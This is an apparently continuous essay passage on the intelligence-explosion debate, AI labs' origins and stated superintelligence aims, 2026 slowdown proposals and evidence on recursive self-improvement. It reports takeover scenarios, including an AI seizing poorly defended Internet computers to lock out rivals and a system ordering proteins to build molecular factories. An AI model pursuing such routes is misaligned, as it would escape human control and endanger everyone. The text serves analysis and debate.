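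The total also doesn't show how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The number grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

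Yudkowsky drew the same distinction for machines. An AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other computers, can use the gain almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait for it to be built. People might have years to react if k is above 1 only with the help of new factories, but very little time if it is above 1 for software alone.

He sketched three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain in ability takes far more work than the last. In one version, the return is only the natural logarithm of the work. An AI that invests 1,000 units gets back about 6.908, and reinvesting those raises the return to only 6.915. Millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would achieve little more than one would, and most skilled people would keep their jobs.

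In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought it was for the world economy. AIs gradually do more of the work, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles within months. Each AI contributes only a small part of this growth.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The first system to reach this point improves itself until it can design proteins, emails the designs to laboratories that deliver the proteins within days, and uses them to build molecular factories. This part resembles Yudkowsky's plan of 2000, in which robots would multiply from a basement. By 2013, however, he thought the result could be very good or very bad, depending on the machine's goals.

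Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle came mainly from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were vastly harder than the last, evolution should have taken much longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. This is a reasonable argument against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, though Yudkowsky admitted his short version was greatly oversimplified. It does not show that difficulty stays low above that level, or that what is easy for natural selection is also easy for engineers.

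Nobody knew the value of k, and it probably wouldn't stay constant, because improvements aren't all alike as uranium atoms are, and researchers tend to make the easiest ones first. If k starts at 2 and falls by 0.5 each round, one improvement leads to about ten in total and the process then stops, even though it began like an explosion. On the other hand, Yudkowsky noted that an intelligent machine will look for a way round an obstacle, whereas uranium doesn't try to push out a control rod.

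The reactor analogy doesn't show which effect is stronger, and Yudkowsky didn't intend it to. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem and asked people with different views to state them precisely enough for past events to prove some of them wrong. Forethought later tried to measure something very similar when it estimated how fast AI software improves compared with the effort put into it. To measure "the Singularity" in a similar way, researchers would first have had to decide what the term meant.

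### One project or many

Yudkowsky attributed the middle scenario roughly to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had argued about it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson thought machines might make the economy double every few months, and he used "singularity" for changes in growth of this kind. But he objected that the growth would be spread over many people, companies and machines, so no single project could leave the rest of the world behind.

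Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer whose work was intelligence amplification in the later sense of the term. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and his team spent years doing so. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. Hanson thought that if any small team could improve itself until it surpassed everyone else, it should have been Engelbart's. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

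Hanson didn't think they had failed for lack of a few brilliant ideas. He doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users, and no small team can supply them all. Hanson saw no reason why a small group of AIs should be different.

He also argued that a lead shrinks when rivals can copy it. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all its competitors, but farming and industry spread much more widely, which he explained mainly by information leaking between groups.

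Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, such as the mouse and a better text editor, had not improved the brains of the engineers who designed them. He used "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity, along with the way early gains help to win later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In the 2013 paper he extended the argument to all of history. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, he argued, but nobody could use the profits to buy a larger or faster brain, whereas an AI could.

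He added that computing power is harder to share than a good idea. Many people can use the same idea at once, but an AI that took over the Internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out. Hanson was not convinced that early successes would help an AI win again any more than they help a human team with good tools.

Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason not to rely too heavily on past growth, but it doesn't show that one project would win. An AI could improve itself very quickly, but so could its rivals if they can copy its methods. A lead matters more when growth is faster. Suppose one project is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If their abilities double every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, and if they double every week, about 67 million times.

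This makes Hanson's position less secure than it looks. He predicted that the economy might double in a month to a year, and if it doubled every month, a six-month lead would be enormous. His position therefore depends on leaks outpacing growth, as they have so far. The leading AI companies have mostly stayed within months of one another because they hire the same people, buy similar chips and learn from each other's papers and products. But people have directed most of that research, and employees carry many of the leaks. An AI that did the research alone could keep its methods secret much more easily.

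## The aims and the words in AI laboratories since 2010

Hanson doubted that one small team could get far ahead of the rest of the world. No team has done so, but several companies now say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence. Some of their founders got the idea, or their first funding, from people connected to the Singularity Institute.

### From the Summit to DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether to solve Friendliness first, is the clearest link between the early proposals and the later laboratories. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his expectations about machine intelligence went back to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he read around 2001. He worked for Goertzel's start-up, Webmind, then wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter. The Singularity Institute's Canadian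 affiliate gave him a $10,000 prize for it. In London he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, who was already giving money to the institute. Thiel's firm invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, putting in £1.4 million according to Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and also a donor to the institute, invested too.

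The links to OpenAI and Anthropic are less direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog and called superhuman machines probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and the email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first large funding round.

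Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI, and Metz's reporting supports him on DeepMind. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is only Altman's opinion, and probably a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent twenty years warning about the danger.

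Nobody has shown that these companies owe their existence to the early advocates. Neural networks were attracting large sums independently of them. After Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won the image-recognition contest of 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid against one another for their tiny company. The Hinton group's methods came from university research and owed nothing to seed AI or Flare. The advocates' documented influence is on what some founders wanted to build and on who paid for the first years. Any estimate of how much later superintelligence would have become a commercial goal without the advocates is conjecture.

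### One ideology or seven?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the pursuit of AGI comes from seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They think the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence survives in the hope of building superior minds.

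In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the claim treated quarrelling groups as one movement and ignored transhumanists on the left. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in *The TESCREAL Bungle* (2024).

The personal connections are real, and several run through the Extropians' mailing list. But the label covers both Altman and Yudkowsky, so it does not predict whether someone wants to build superintelligence or ban it. Even where the descent from eugenics holds, it does not show that building AGI is wrong. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but a system that is supposed to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can show that it is safe. Companies now test their systems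 on thousands of tasks, which helps, but users and agents keep finding tasks that nobody tested.

### "AGI", "takeoff" and "transformative AI"

In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" to describe systems that could replace human intelligence in industry or war. A few years later, Goertzel needed a title for a book of essays on machines with broad abilities, as opposed to programs for one task. Legg suggested the same phrase, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book appeared in 2007, and an annual conference followed.

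OpenAI's 2018 Charter made the term AGI much more specific by defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about jobs, so a machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still not qualify. The Charter also promises that if a careful project with similar values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise is weak because OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualifies, but few companies have made any promise of the kind. Some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI also depended on when AGI arrived. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that AGI had arrived.

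Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, preferred to define AGI by a series of levels rather than a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (2023) calls a general system "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of mental tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms everybody.

Vinge and his critics spoke of a hard or soft takeoff in the 1990s. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

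In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the safest combination was probably AGI soon and a slow takeoff. One reason was that more computers would accumulate during a delay, so the first capable program could suddenly run on an enormous number of them. Good had made much the same argument for starting early in 1959. The argument is less persuasive from OpenAI, which is buying computers as fast as it can.

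"Transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. In 2016 he defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Defining AI by its effects avoids arguments about whether a machine really thinks, but people may be able to apply the definition only after the change has happened. Anthropic uses the term in its mission, and Karnofsky later joined the company. Amodei prefers "powerful AI". He wrote in 2024 that "AGI" had gathered too much science-fiction baggage. People on LessWrong had made nearly the same objection to "singularity" in 2012.

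### Superintelligence as a stated goal

Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had already co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Suleyman that November. The companies have committed themselves to rather different things in their own statements.

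| Company | Stated aim | What the words commit it to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" | Research towards superintelligence, with no test of success |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Selling nothing else first, and keeping safety ahead of ability |
| Meta | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Wide distribution, with each person directing the machine |
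| Microsoft | "humanist superintelligence" | Systems within limits, often for one field such as medicine |
| Anthropic | "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | A safe outcome, whoever builds the machine |

Meta's stated aim is closer to Vinge's intelligence amplification than to Good's machine. A medical system that surpasses every doctor but can do nothing else would meet Microsoft's aim, though it would be too narrow to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Safe Superintelligence has the purest version of the old goal. It plans to advance "as fast as possible" as long as safety stays ahead, but offers outsiders no way to check whether safety is ahead.

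The US government has since broadened the word's meaning much further. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, including spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

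"Singularity" also returned, in Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman then described AI's help with AI research as a larval form of recursive self-improvement, and predicted that robots would do useful work in the real world by 2027. These three claims draw on the three schools that Yudkowsky separated in 2007. The first and third conflict, because nobody past Vinge's event horizon should be able to make such a forecast. Altman mostly meant something like Kurzweil's smooth curve. The word commits OpenAI to little, because a singularity that has already begun and feels normal is compatible with almost any event.

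### Reasons for building it

Amodei has given the fullest recent account of why a company that fears AI builds it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he hopes for cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Yudkowsky's reason for building superintelligence in 2000 was that 150,000 people die every day. Both arguments have force because AI might prevent many deaths, but neither establishes how many deaths would justify a given risk to everyone.

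Of the reasons given for building superintelligence, competition has changed the least. I. J. Good thought that rivalry between countries would keep people from stopping the machines, and Vinge thought a ban would only determine who got them first. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first.

The argument that careful developers should build AI has changed more. Yudkowsky's 2001 version required the careful project to finish first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says his "Race to the Top" means getting competitors to copy good practices, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says competitors do copy them. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and those companies then become much more interested in it. He concludes that Anthropic can make the world less risky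 than it would be without the company.

This argument is better than the old one because it can work even if the careful company comes second. But Amodei concedes that it works best if the company leads, and that leading speeds everyone up. Whether the company does any good depends on which effect is larger. If its example cut every developer's risk by a fifth and the extra haste raised it by a quarter, the risk would be unchanged. Amodei thinks his company's record settles the question, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

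Two early reasons for building superintelligence have nearly vanished from the companies' statements. One was Good's claim that humanity needs the machine in order to survive, and the other was that the machine is humanity's rightful successor. The pursuit of profit has partly replaced them. Yudkowsky ruled out investors in 2000 because they would want to own the result. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

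### Calls to stop and calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of deep learning, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The proposal is narrower than Joy's relinquishment because it covers only one technology and sets conditions for lifting the ban.

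A ban on superintelligence would be hard to write because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce one. A working ban would have to set a limit well below superintelligence and defend that limit against companies with products to sell. Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in December 2026 to ban superintelligence, but the official vocabulary is too broad to define such a ban. As the September order uses the word, it also covers spam filters.

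In 2026 the companies' leaders began asking for a slower pace. In June Anthropic said that laboratories should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), in which he recalled the night in 2023 when he realised he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Pachocki's position, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it in a commentary with the same title (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that recursive self-improvement will arrive within a few years, nobody is prepared, and OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it needs to but can't manage alone. Amodei's first essay appeared six days later, and the heads of other large AI companies added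 their support, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and leaves enforcement to the companies. Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

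Amodei put numbers on his proposal in November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little this was, and compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

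Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six legal waits of 90 days to about a year and a half, roughly the time Amodei says he needs. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, since the previous model can continue the research during each wait. So the voluntary wait is close to symbolic, as Häggström says, but the legal one might not be. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has expressed greater fears than those behind either proposal, though his plans go no further. Giella quotes his view that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

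### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are sometimes using different definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and adds, "We are not there yet." In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, meaning that AI was helping people build better AI. Good's intelligence explosion needs each round of help to make the next round at least as productive, but it does not strictly need full autonomy.

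Many figures show that the help is large. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day of work its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Neither figure measures progress, because code is an input and agents may do a great deal of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

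In a November report that Anthropic commissioned, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", which amounts to about ten months of extra progress in a year. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be.

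Around 2024, when OpenAI started training its models to reason at length, their scores on a standard index of capability began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In a later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up isn't simply the same improvement arriving late. Nobody credited the first speed-up to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time, and nostalgebraist argues that if agents had since added a second, some company's scores should now be rising four times as fast as before. Epoch AI, a research group, also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures shows none. That measure gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

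The newest evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text before any further training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words in a text, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both.

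In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 14 per cent a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls more in six months than it did in the three years before the break. The change is striking because each further cut of the same size normally takes a growing multiple of computing power.

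It is much weaker evidence about what caused the change, because the curve would look the same whether people, AI agents or more computers had produced the gains. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once, on computers that were already in place. The dates fit, and OpenAI's president described the model at the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition. A backlog would explain a sudden drop without any self-improvement, and as gw says, METR's analysis should have included this explanation.

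The measurement has its own problems. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but observes that the loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved enormously. The improvement came from later training, which the measure leaves out. In the clearest case, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The loss also seems to change without a matching change in capability, since the broad capability indexes show no break to match the one in the loss. METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use a long answer,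 according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Pachocki published the record as a possible basis for shared limits that laboratories would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks loss is a flawed limit, partly because a company could stay within it and put its effort into later training instead.

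Pachocki also thinks AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. That would be a better test than anything in the present record. Two straight lines show only one change of pace, whereas in an intelligence explosion the fall in loss would keep getting steeper. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. It should steepen again, without a matching increase in computers or staff, if AI's contributions are speeding up further contributions.
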